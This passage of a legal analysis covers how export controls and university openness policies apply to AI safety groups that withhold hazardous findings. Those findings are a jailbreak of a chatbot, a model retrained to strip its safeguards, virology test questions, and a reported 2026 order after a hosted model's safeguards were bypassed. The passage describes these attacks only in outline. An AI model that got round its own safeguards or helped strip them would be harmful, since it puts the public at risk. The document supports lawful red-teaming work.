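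Section 734.7 separately exempts published material, and posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. Researchers can also send a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or others doing fundamental research, if they intend it to become public once accepted. Talks are exempt if the conference is open, meaning that anyone technically qualified may apply to attend and the audience may take notes. A closed workshop where AI safety researchers exchanged jailbreaks and nobody could take notes would not qualify.

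Section 734.7 makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. These stay under the EAR even when they are on the internet. As of August 2026, the section had no similar exception for model weights or jailbreaks.

### Inputs and equipment

The exclusion covers technology and software that research produces, but not controlled technology, software or equipment that researchers bring in to do it. Note 1 to paragraph (a) states this for technology and software, and the bureau's guidance states it for physical objects. In one example, an American and a British university study how Marburg virus spreads, with no limits on publication. They can discuss their methods and results without a licence, and foreign nationals can work on the American side. Sending virus samples to Britain still requires a licence. Two commenters asked the bureau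 in 2015 to exempt the physical products of fundamental research, and it refused because the reasons for the exclusion applied only to technology and software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its guidance on chemical and biological items that a foreign national who only operates controlled equipment does not need a deemed export licence. The EAR normally count technology as "use" technology only if it covers installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing as well as operation.

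Confidential inputs are the most likely to cause export control problems for an AI group. The open-weight model behind finding B was already public, so the group could share the original with anyone. If a developer gave the group an unreleased model, or documents on how its safeguards worked, and required the group to keep them secret, that material could be subject to the EAR even if the group's own conclusions weren't. The developer should then ask the nationality of everyone who will see the material before sharing it.

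### Military research and foreign exemptions

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military goods and technical data. Their exclusion for university research is part of the definition of public domain information and is narrower than the Commerce version. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States qualifies. The research loses the exclusion if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions on publication", or if the government funds the work and specific controls on access and dissemination apply. Unlike the Commerce rules, the ITAR text does not list reviews that leave the exclusion intact, and it has no provisions on voluntary government review or on restrictions that have ended.

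The State Department proposed some of these provisions in 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted State's draft language on voluntary review because it found that language clearer than its own, but State postponed its own revision, and the ITAR still does not include the language. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that unpublished results may not count as public domain under the ITAR until the relevant government agency approves their release. An AI safety group would most likely encounter these rules through a military contract, such as one to test a model built into a weapons system.

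Britain and the European Union exempt research according to its purpose. Both use control lists based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods. These lists exempt technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles rather than to achieve a practical aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015) proposed using the Wassenaar definition of basic research in the American exclusion, alongside a definition of applied research. The bureau dropped both definitions from the final rule because it thought the important question was whether researchers would publish freely.

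A study of why dangerous knowledge survives safety training might therefore count as basic research in Britain or the EU, while a jailbreak developed to get a product fixed probably would not, at least until it was published. Withholding the prompts would not by itself end the basic research exemption, which depends on the aim of the work. Neither system has a general equivalent of the deemed export, so showing a file to a foreign student in the laboratory is not normally an export, although emailing it to a colleague out of Britain or out of the EU can be. British law also controls some transfers within the country that are linked to weapons of mass destruction, which could matter for finding B's virology questions.

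### Why publishing is freer than sharing

Note 2 to paragraph (a) of the American exclusion creates the greatest difficulty for hazardous findings. If a researcher, institution or company decides to keep technology or software from the research restricted, it becomes subject to the EAR, provided it is the kind of item the EAR cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security expressly applies this to investigators who voluntarily leave methods or results out of a paper "because of security concerns". The omitted information becomes subject to the EAR, while the rest of the research keeps the exclusion.

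If the group posts finding A's prompts on a public website, the EAR do not apply, even though criminals and hostile governments can read them. If the group withholds the prompts but sends them to one trusted researcher in Zurich, who wants to check the result and has promised to keep them secret, that may be an export. Showing the withheld prompts to a new doctoral student from abroad may be a deemed export. The professor could perhaps still teach them to a whole class, because the EAR exempt instruction in a university's listed courses, even when the professor discusses unpublished results with foreign students. However, the bureau's answer on teaching does not cover results that a professor has decided never to publish.

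The rule makes more sense for the secrets its drafters had in mind. Export controls work only while somebody holds the information and can refuse to pass it on. The bureau says it leaves published patents alone because anyone can read them. Secrecy is also a fair sign that information has military or commercial value. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as the bureau was then called, wrote that whether research was fundamental depended mainly on the "actual and intended openness" of its results. But with a jailbreak, the group withholds the prompts to reduce the number of people who can misuse them, and the law then regulates the few transfers the group still wants to make.

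One argument for regulating those transfers is that if a group considers something too dangerous for the public, the government has an interest in which foreigners receive it. A professor's judgement that someone in Zurich is trustworthy is a weak safeguard. On that view, the freedom to publish is the anomaly, and some proposals would narrow it. Either way, the incentives are bad. A group that wants a simple legal position can publish everything, which spreads the danger, or share the withheld materials with no foreigners, which prevents colleagues abroad from checking the work.

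Note 2 affects only what the authors hold back. The bureau says it does not apply retroactively, so sharing the material with the foreign students before the decision to withhold it was not an unlicensed export. The withheld material may need no licence for most recipients.

The EAR may not cover Finding A's prompts at all. Information is subject to the EAR only if it counts as "technology", which broadly means information for the development, production or use of an item. A prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave is closer to an instruction for operating it, and operation alone is not normally "use". If this reading is right, the group could send the prompts abroad even if it didn't intend to publish them. The reading is weaker for a technical account of why the safeguard fails, because that might help somebody develop another model. It doesn't apply to a program that generates attacks automatically,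 because the EAR cover software separately. The group can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion, but under section 734.3(d) nobody may rely on such an opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

### Whether a delay ends the intention to publish

Many groups want to withhold a finding only until somebody fixes the problem. The EAR don't state whether such a delay counts as a decision to keep the material "restricted" under Note 2.

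The history of the text supports the view that researchers can choose to delay publication without bringing their work under export controls. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) treated company research as fundamental only when the researchers were free to publish "without restriction or delay" on proprietary or national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft of the present rule also contained the words "or delay". One commenter objected that authors often publish late for reasons unrelated to the content or sensitivity of their results. The bureau removed the words and explained that the key point was whether the researcher was able to publish without restriction. A professor who could publish tomorrow but chooses to wait until 1 March still has that freedom.

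This argument has a weakness, because the commenter was defending delays unrelated to sensitivity, while a jailbreak is held back only because it is sensitive. Someone at the bureau could accept the entire 2016 explanation and still treat the hold as a temporary decision to restrict. The better reading is that a short delay with a fixed date, chosen by the authors, preserves the exclusion. Paragraph (b) accepts that a patent review can delay a paper without changing the authors' intention to publish, and a group with a submitted manuscript and a publication date plainly intends to publish.

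If that reading is wrong, the group would have to treat the prompts as subject to the EAR, but perhaps for only ninety days. Under Note 1 to paragraph (b), results that lost the exclusion because the researchers had accepted restrictions regain it once all the restrictions have expired or been removed. The note would not excuse an unlicensed export made before then.

A group can also voluntarily submit its paper to the United States government for prepublication review. Under Note 2 to paragraph (b), the research still counts as intended for publication if the group releases it in line with the review and any resulting controls. The bureau gives the example of a group studying anthrax that accepts a national security review. Its research stays fundamental if the group complies, but anything the review keeps out of the paper becomes subject to the EAR. The option is therefore useful for a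 group that expects to publish nearly everything. It does not cover review by a company or a foreign government, so sending finding A to the British AI Security Institute would not qualify.

The most doubtful case is a delay that lets a company fix a flaw, because paragraph (b) doesn't list it among the permitted reviews. The developer of finding A's model is not reviewing the paper for patents, and unless it gave the group confidential information, it has none to protect. It may not be a sponsor either. Much depends on who controls the publication date. If the professor tells the developer that the paper will appear in ninety days regardless, the group has accepted no restriction, and the developer's review is only a courtesy. If the group signs terms that forbid publication until the developer agrees, it is not free to publish and has probably lost the exclusion for the time being. Stony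 Brook's guide lists the power to delay publication "indefinitely" among the terms that may affect the exclusion.

A signed promise to wait exactly ninety days falls between these cases. The group could argue that it accepted the delay to protect the public, and that paragraph (c) mentions only restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. But paragraph (b) requires freedom to publish "without restriction", whatever the reason. The bureau's 2016 questions and answers do not discuss a delay to fix a security flaw. A university lawyer would be sensible to advise the professor to choose the publication date without promising anyone to wait.

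Universities usually ask about plans to withhold results too early, when a project is first funded. Carnegie Mellon University's *Export Compliance Questions Upon Award* asks researchers whether they intend to withhold any results and warns that a yes may bring the project under the university's policy on restricted research. At that point, a professor can honestly answer no without knowing that the project will produce a jailbreak. The group should therefore tell the university's export control office as soon as it considers withholding something, and keep a dated record of what it intends to publish.

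### Finding A in three cases

In the first case, the group publishes the paper and the prompts immediately. The EAR do not apply to either. The two foreign students can work on the project throughout, and the group can send the manuscript to foreign co-authors and reviewers before publication. This is legally the simplest case, but it is also the most dangerous in practice because the developer has had no time to patch the model.

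In the second case, the professor tells the developer about the jailbreak and sets a publication date ninety days away. On the better reading, the prompts stay excluded from export controls throughout, so the foreign students can keep working and the developer's engineers can receive the prompts, even if some are foreign nationals or work abroad. To be safe, the group should finish the manuscript, state in writing that it will publish the prompts with the paper, and avoid giving the developer a veto over publication. It could also wait until publication to send the prompts to anyone abroad who doesn't need them for the fix. If the group repeatedly postpones publication at the developer's request, its claim that it is free to publish gets weaker each time.

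In the third case, the group withholds the prompts permanently. The paper, including its description of the method, remains excluded from the EAR. From the day the group decides to withhold the prompts, they are subject to the EAR if they count as technology or software. The group then has to check whether it needs a licence before it sends them to the researcher in Zurich or shows them to a new foreign student. The students who helped write the prompts already know their contents, and the bureau's rule against retroactive effect covers what they saw earlier. It is less clear that they can keep receiving new versions. The group may not need a licence for any of these disclosures.

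The second case turns into the third if the group changes its mind about publishing. Suppose the developer's patch fails on day eighty and the group decides never to release the prompts. The prompts, though unchanged, become subject to the EAR that day.

### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for exporting research results. His case fell under the ITAR, and the restrictions came from a contract. According to *Why the Professor Went to Prison* (Golden, 2012), in April 2005 the US Air Force awarded a contract of nearly $750,000 to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Knoxville company co-founded by Roth's former student Daniel Sherman, to develop plasma actuators for military drones. Plasma actuators are electrical devices that control the flow of air over a wing. The company, in which Roth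 owned a small share, gave him and the university a subcontract worth $73,000 a year.

The contract and subcontract barred foreign nationals from the project, but the university official who reviewed the subcontract missed the problem. Roth had signed a document acknowledging the export controls, yet he proposed two research assistants, Truman Bonds, who was American, and Xin Dai, who was Chinese. At first Bonds handled the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. This soon became impractical, and the two began sharing reports. In 2006 Roth proposed replacing Dai with an Iranian student. The company refused, and Roth took the dispute to the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon.

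Roth told Witherspoon that the subject of the research was in the public domain. Witherspoon concluded that the data was controlled and warned Roth not to take any of it on an upcoming lecture tour of China. Roth took a printed project report anyway, along with further reports on a flash drive and a laptop holding a controlled proposal for another military project. Nobody opened the electronic files in China, but Roth asked Dai to send a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

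A jury convicted Roth in 2008 on one count of conspiracy, fifteen of illegal exports and one of wire fraud. He received a four-year prison sentence (Department of Justice, *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*). The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* describes the case as the first conviction for a deemed export. Prosecutors did not charge the university, which had reported the matter to the government.

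On appeal, Roth argued that the project had not yet put actuators on a military aircraft. In *USA v. John Roth, et al* (Martin, 2011), the appeals court held that the controls covered every stage of a project whose final aim was a military drone. The court also held that prosecutors had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the items were on the list of controlled munitions.

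Roth's public domain argument had some basis. Golden reports that at least half a dozen countries were studying plasma actuators and that the regulations did not name the devices as controlled. But the Air Force had restricted the results of Roth's project, and under the ITAR the exclusion does not cover government-funded university research with such restrictions, however academic the subject.

Unlike Roth, a group that holds back a jailbreak on its own initiative has no contract barring foreign students, and its research probably has no military purpose. An honest mistake is also unlikely to lead to a conviction under the arms export law, since the judge in Roth's case told the jury that a person who believes in good faith that their conduct is lawful does not act wilfully. Good faith would be harder to claim after a warning like Witherspoon's, so a professor whose export control office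 objects to a transfer should stop until the office is satisfied.

The case also shows that a laboratory working without the exclusion may turn away foreign applicants. In 2012, six of the eight projects at the University of Notre Dame's flow physics centre were export-controlled. Its director told Golden that he turned down applicants from the Middle East because getting them approved, or keeping them on separate basic research, was "just too difficult".

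## What export law requires when the exclusion does not apply

Most transfers between academics do not require a licence, so a group that loses the exclusion for part of a project usually will not need one. But it has to check before each new transfer, which it never had to do while the exclusion applied.

### From classification to licence

The group starts by classifying the item. The Commerce Control List sorts controlled goods, software and technology into entries with codes such as 4D004, where 4 stands for computers and D for software. Anything subject to the EAR that matches no entry is classed as EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence.

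The group then checks the destination. Each control list entry gives reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart shows exports to which countries need a licence for each reason. If a foreign student in the laboratory will see the material, the group looks up the student's country instead.

The group then checks who will receive the item and what they will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List names organisations, including some universities, that need a licence to receive items others can receive without one. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures after supplying an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. Some end-use rules cover even EAR99 items. For example,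 an exporter needs a licence to send such an item if they know it will help someone make biological weapons, and being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.

If these checks indicate that the group needs a licence, it looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. It has to apply for a licence only if no exception fits. The regulations allow 90 days for a decision, but Miller & Chevalier report that the bureau processed applications more slowly in 2025 and early 2026.

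A university's export control office can look up countries and screen names by itself. Deciding how a file is classified and whether an exception applies requires a lawyer working with someone who understands the file. Even companies with their own trade staff get these rules wrong. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million. According to Miller & Chevalier, its staff had decided whether goods assembled in South Korea still counted as American by using a test from import law that does not appear in the EAR.

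### The virology questions

The test questions are the part of finding B most likely to need a licence. Entry 1C351 lists dangerous pathogens and toxins, and entry 1E001 controls technology for developing or producing them, but only technology "required" for that purpose, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the controlled result.

A question about why a cell culture died could concern thousands of harmless viruses, so it is probably EAR99. A question about raising the yield of a listed virus, together with its answer, might fall under 1E001. The group would then need a licence to send it to any country, including Canada, or to show it to any foreign student. The group can share an answer copied from a published protocol without a licence, but the test is valuable because of questions whose answers are hard to find in print.

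The group should therefore classify the set question by question. A virologist can mark the questions that concern listed pathogens, and the lawyer can then judge those. If the group stores the marked questions separately, it can treat the rest as EAR99 and send them to the researcher in Zurich after the usual checks on the recipient.

### Code and exploit tools

Finding B's code consists of a training script that removes the safeguards and a program that asks the model the questions. No entry describes either, so both are probably EAR99. The classification could be different if the group had built a tool for breaking into computers.

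In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of tools for "intrusion software", partly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The American definition covers software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

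Entries 4A005 and 4D004 cover equipment and software specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and entry 4E001 covers technology for developing it. The list does not control intrusion software itself, so a single exploit (code that takes advantage of one flaw) is not listed merely because it is intrusion software. A platform that writes exploits and sends them to their targets may be listed, as may a detailed explanation of how to develop an exploit.

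When the bureau proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. American negotiators took the problem back to Wassenaar, whose members agreed on changes in 2017, and the revised American rule took effect in March 2022. The controls on technology in 4E001 no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which covers reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them. A professor may therefore explain an exploit in full to a software maintainer in Germany. The carve-out does not cover sending the same explanation to a German academic who is merely curious. It also does not cover sending anyone the attack platform itself, because the platform is software and the carve-out applies only to technology.

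Licence Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) covers many of the remaining cases. It permits exports of these items to most countries, except embargoed ones such as Iran and Cuba. It also restricts exports to many foreign governments and to private recipients in countries such as China and Russia. The limits on private recipients do not apply to vulnerability disclosure or to deemed exports. A Chinese doctoral student in an American laboratory can therefore usually work on a controlled tool without a licence, but an Iranian student usually can't. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the item will be used to attack systems without the owner's permission.

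Finding A's prompts probably do not count as intrusion software. The EAR describe protective countermeasures as techniques that make sure code executes safely, such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is not such a technique. An agent built to make a jailbroken model write exploits and launch them would be much closer to falling under 4D004. The lawyer would have to decide whether the group had "specially designed" it for that purpose, and the group would have a better case for a general research tool with many uses than for a program that only attacks.

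### Model weights and the diffusion rule

The list has had an entry for model weights only once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It mainly concerned chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, which the public cannot download. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the entry would at first have covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export these models' weights to most places under a licence exception.

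The rule exempted open-weight models, since a licence cannot restrict access to a file that anyone can already download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Finding B's stripped copy would probably have been exempt even if the group had kept it private, because retraining a model to drop its safeguards does not normally make it more capable than the leading open models. A threshold based on training operations would not have covered the hazard anyway, since removing safeguards takes very little computing.

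The entry never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the end of the rule in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) and told enforcement staff not to enforce it. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. The investment writer Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the bureau has since formally repealed it, apparently as part of a wider rule on chips that took effect on 19 November 2026.

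A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations may also become outdated. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, reviving the rule unchanged could leave some of the most advanced models uncontrolled.

The control list has no entry for model weights, so finding B's modified model is probably EAR99, if it is subject to the EAR at all. The foreign students can work with the model, and the group can send it to Zurich if the group has no reason to suspect a weapons purpose. The lawyer's main job is to check whether the bureau has added a control since the last transfer, because the bureau can impose one on a particular company or university without changing the list.

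### The order of 12 June 2026

The AI company Anthropic learned this three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

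At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

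The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

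Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers who had the Amazon report could repeat the test. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. He said another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for the assessment work, according to S&P Global (2026).

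The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

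On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often.

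### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used one to cut off access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that these letters often come before broader public rules.

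Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about those services. It is much harder to see how that worry justified requiring a licence for a Canadian.

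The order also conflicted with the bureau's earlier advice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website after the order. Congress seemed to share that view. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

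Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control. Weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but a hosted model's weights never leave the company's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. An individual answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. The order stopped access to the running model, and access alone is the hardest of the three to call an export.

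Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access amounts to handing over the model, because a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers. Under the EAR, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a determined engineer might reconstruct the source code from it. It would be strange to treat a chatbot's replies more strictly, since they reveal less about the model than a finished program reveals about its source code. The argument about dangerous answers is stronger, but the letter named the two models without specifying which answers or controlled items the government had in mind.

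The procedure was also open to challenge. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capabilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, and said that an "is informed" letter did not need their agreement.

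A lawsuit filed on 23 June might have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order exceeded the 2018 act. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court probably had little left to cancel. No court appears to have ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

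### Foreign students and hosted models

The November 2026 chip rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes as a measure on remote access to advanced chips and servers, does not settle the question either. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the use of advanced chips in a data centre may require a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. A Chinese student in Ohio who sends prompts to a chatbot falls outside that condition because the student is not a company based in China. The bureau attached the control to the chips and what their owners do with them, so it did not have to declare that remote use is itself an export.

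The hypothetical group's foreign students can therefore use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same export terms as their American colleagues, although Anthropic still limits who may use Mythos 5. Those export terms could change within an afternoon. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily before releasing a model.

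The exclusion would not protect the students if a similar order were issued, because it covers only what a research project produces, and a hosted model is an input. The exemption of 26 June would not have helped them much either, because it covered approved organisations and their foreign employees. Even at an approved university, a doctoral student funded by a fellowship might not count as an employee.

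An order like this also affects people who never open the chatbot. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that coding tools and automated agents may pass a foreign user's requests to a restricted model without the user noticing, especially if the tools switch to the newest model automatically. A laboratory where everyone shares one account has the same problem. The professor should know which tools call which models and be able to turn off automatic upgrades.

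In June, a report much like finding A led to an order that would have barred foreign students in a jailbreak research group from using Fable 5. In practice, everyone lost access for more than two weeks, and researchers in the middle of an experiment on the model had to stop or start again on another one. A group that cannot tolerate such an interruption should run at least part of its study on an open-weight model stored on its own machines, because a letter to the developer would not cut off its access.

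## What universities' own rules on secrecy allow

A university might not let a research group withhold its prompts or weights, even when export law does. Stanford adopted the core of its present rules on secret research in 1969, and MIT did so in 1975, after students and faculty protested against military work on campus during the Vietnam War. The drafters mainly wanted to stop governments and companies from imposing secrecy on scholars. The rules are much less clear about whether a professor may choose to keep something secret.

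### What makes research secret or restricted

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) bars any research programme that requires secrecy. A programme falls under the ban if it meets any of these tests:

- part of the contract or grant that sets it up cannot be freely published;
- the researchers can reasonably expect an outside sponsor to restrict publication for more than 90 days while it checks for its own confidential information;
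- the work depends so heavily on confidential data that a group member who couldn't see the data would be unable to take part fully in the intellectually significant parts.

A sponsor may check a manuscript, but a four-month check counts as secrecy. Stanford's dean of research can approve a contract with a longer delay if that is in the best interests of the research. Whoever requests approval must explain why the delay is needed, state who will control publication, and guarantee that the investigator can publish within a defined period whatever happens.

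Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) allows a longer delay and covers more kinds of research. It defines restricted research as all classified research and "any proprietary or other research" that requires delaying publication of the results by more than six months. The words "or other" extend the policy to projects without a company or government agency behind them. Academic departments may not do restricted research. Only the university's semi-autonomous units, such as the Software Engineering Institute, may do it, and professors who want to take part must work as consultants or take formal leave from their departments.

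MIT's main rule has no time limit. A campus project needs the provost's advance permission if it requires classification or the "imposition of other restrictions on publication or access", according to the text that MIT (2025) quotes in its export compliance plan. The provost can approve only work that is crucial to MIT's teaching, and only if the national good clearly requires the exception. MIT's faculty committee reported in 2002 that provosts had approved no such project since 1975.

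That figure is more than twenty years old, and MIT now makes limited exceptions. Its vice president for research can approve projects that use export-controlled equipment or information, as long as the results stay open. MIT still refuses to submit proposals whose results would not qualify as fundamental research.

### Exceptions and universities that accept restricted work

Harvard University's *Openness in Research* (2014) also rules out classified research and sponsors' vetoes, but it recognises rare cases in which sensitive technology makes it inappropriate to distribute results immediately. A professor who wants to accept a restriction sends a request to the dean of the school. After a preliminary review, the Office of the Vice Provost for Research and the dean make the final decision together.

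The procedure has two drawbacks for a hazardous finding. First, Harvard's officials weigh the knowledge a project could produce against the damage it could do to the open atmosphere on campus. This leaves out possible harm to the public, which would be the whole reason for the request in the case of finding B. Second, the procedure begins with a research agreement that imposes the restriction, so a professor who has a dangerous file but no sponsor has no agreement to submit.

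Dartmouth's rule better fits hazardous AI safety findings. A committee can exempt a project from the college's ban on nondisclosure for compelling reasons of public policy, and the guidelines give public health and safety as an example alongside national security. The restriction must go no further than necessary, the professor must intend most of their research for open publication, and the interests of students and postdoctoral researchers must be protected. Northeastern University's *Policy on Openness In Research* also allows for a few compelling instances in which the best interests of society will weigh against openness.

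Other universities will accept restricted work if enough senior people agree. Iowa State University's *Restrictions on Reporting Research Results* allows classified projects in very rare cases, with the approval of the vice president for research, the provost and the president. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* (2010) requires either that the restricted results be a small part of the project or that the sponsor allow the researchers to publish reports that omit the restricted material. The research must also have academic merit, and the restrictions must not harm anyone's case for promotion. The professor applies to the dean at least 30 days before the sponsor's deadline, the executive vice president for research reviews the request, and the provost settles any disagreement between them. The sponsor pays for the extra security.

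University of Louisville rules define research as sensitive if the sponsoring agency or another government body must approve its release. The power to comment on a paper, or to delay it for up to about 90 days, does not count as approval. This definition is clear, but it depends entirely on who controls publication, not on what the research contains. If the hypothetical group were at Louisville and withheld finding B's weights on its own initiative, the university would treat the project as ordinary research.

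### When the researcher decides to withhold

Universities apply most of these policies by checking paperwork. Stanford University's *Openness in Research Checklist* tells staff to look for restrictions in calls for proposals, award notices, nondisclosure agreements and other documents from sponsored projects. A professor who leaves some prompts out of a paper produces no such document, so these checks would miss the omission. This gap is partly deliberate, at least at MIT, where the 2002 committee noted that it had not considered how individual faculty who stay within MIT policy communicate their findings.

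Some universities address the question indirectly in how they describe the freedom to publish. The University of Saskatchewan (2002) lets scholars decide whether to submit their results for publication. Under the University of Nebraska's *Openness in Research Publications*, however, faculty have a right to disseminate their results and "are obligated to do so". The University of Alberta's *Delay of Research Publication Procedure* also refers to both a right and an obligation. A professor who publishes a paper but withholds one file has arguably met that obligation, though suppressing a finding altogether would be hard to reconcile with it.

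The strictest wording is in the University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information*, which forbids employees to agree to restrictions on publication, even in a verbal side agreement, or to "otherwise engage in behavior that restricts publication". The guidance is about keeping research eligible for the export exclusion, so it is more naturally read as a ban on deals with outsiders, though taken literally it would also stop a Berkeley professor from withholding a jailbreak for a week. Even the narrower reading could cover a professor who promises a developer over the telephone to hold a paper until the patch is ready. MIT's committee worried similarly about "handshake agreements" with sponsors, which faculty sometimes felt they had to make to get funding.

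Carnegie Mellon University asks award holders whether there is "any reason" they would withhold results. That includes a researcher's own decision, so a professor who already expects to hold back finding B for safety reasons must answer yes. A yes does not automatically forbid the project, but the contracts office or the export compliance group will contact the professor. The university does not ask this question about research without an award.

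### Holds of 45 days, 120 days and nine months

Whether a research group may withhold an entire finished paper on a hazardous finding depends on the university, how long the group withholds it and who made the decision.

| Length of hold | Stanford, author's choice | Stanford, sponsor's requirement | Carnegie Mellon, author's choice | Carnegie Mellon, sponsor's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
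| 45 days | No rule against it | Allowed for patents or for review and comment | Allowed | Probably allowed, but not for students' degree work |
| 120 days | No rule against it | Needs the dean's approval | Allowed | Probably allowed, but not for students' degree work |
| Nine months | No rule against it | Needs the dean's approval | Probably barred from departments | Barred from departments |

Stanford's rules on delaying publication depend on who imposes the delay. The author can wait nine months without asking anybody, while a sponsor that wants 120 days needs the dean's approval. The author's freedom fits poorly with the policy's opening principle that all interested persons should have access to the data, the processes and the results. But the ban applies only to programmes that meet one of the three tests, and an author's own delay meets none of them.

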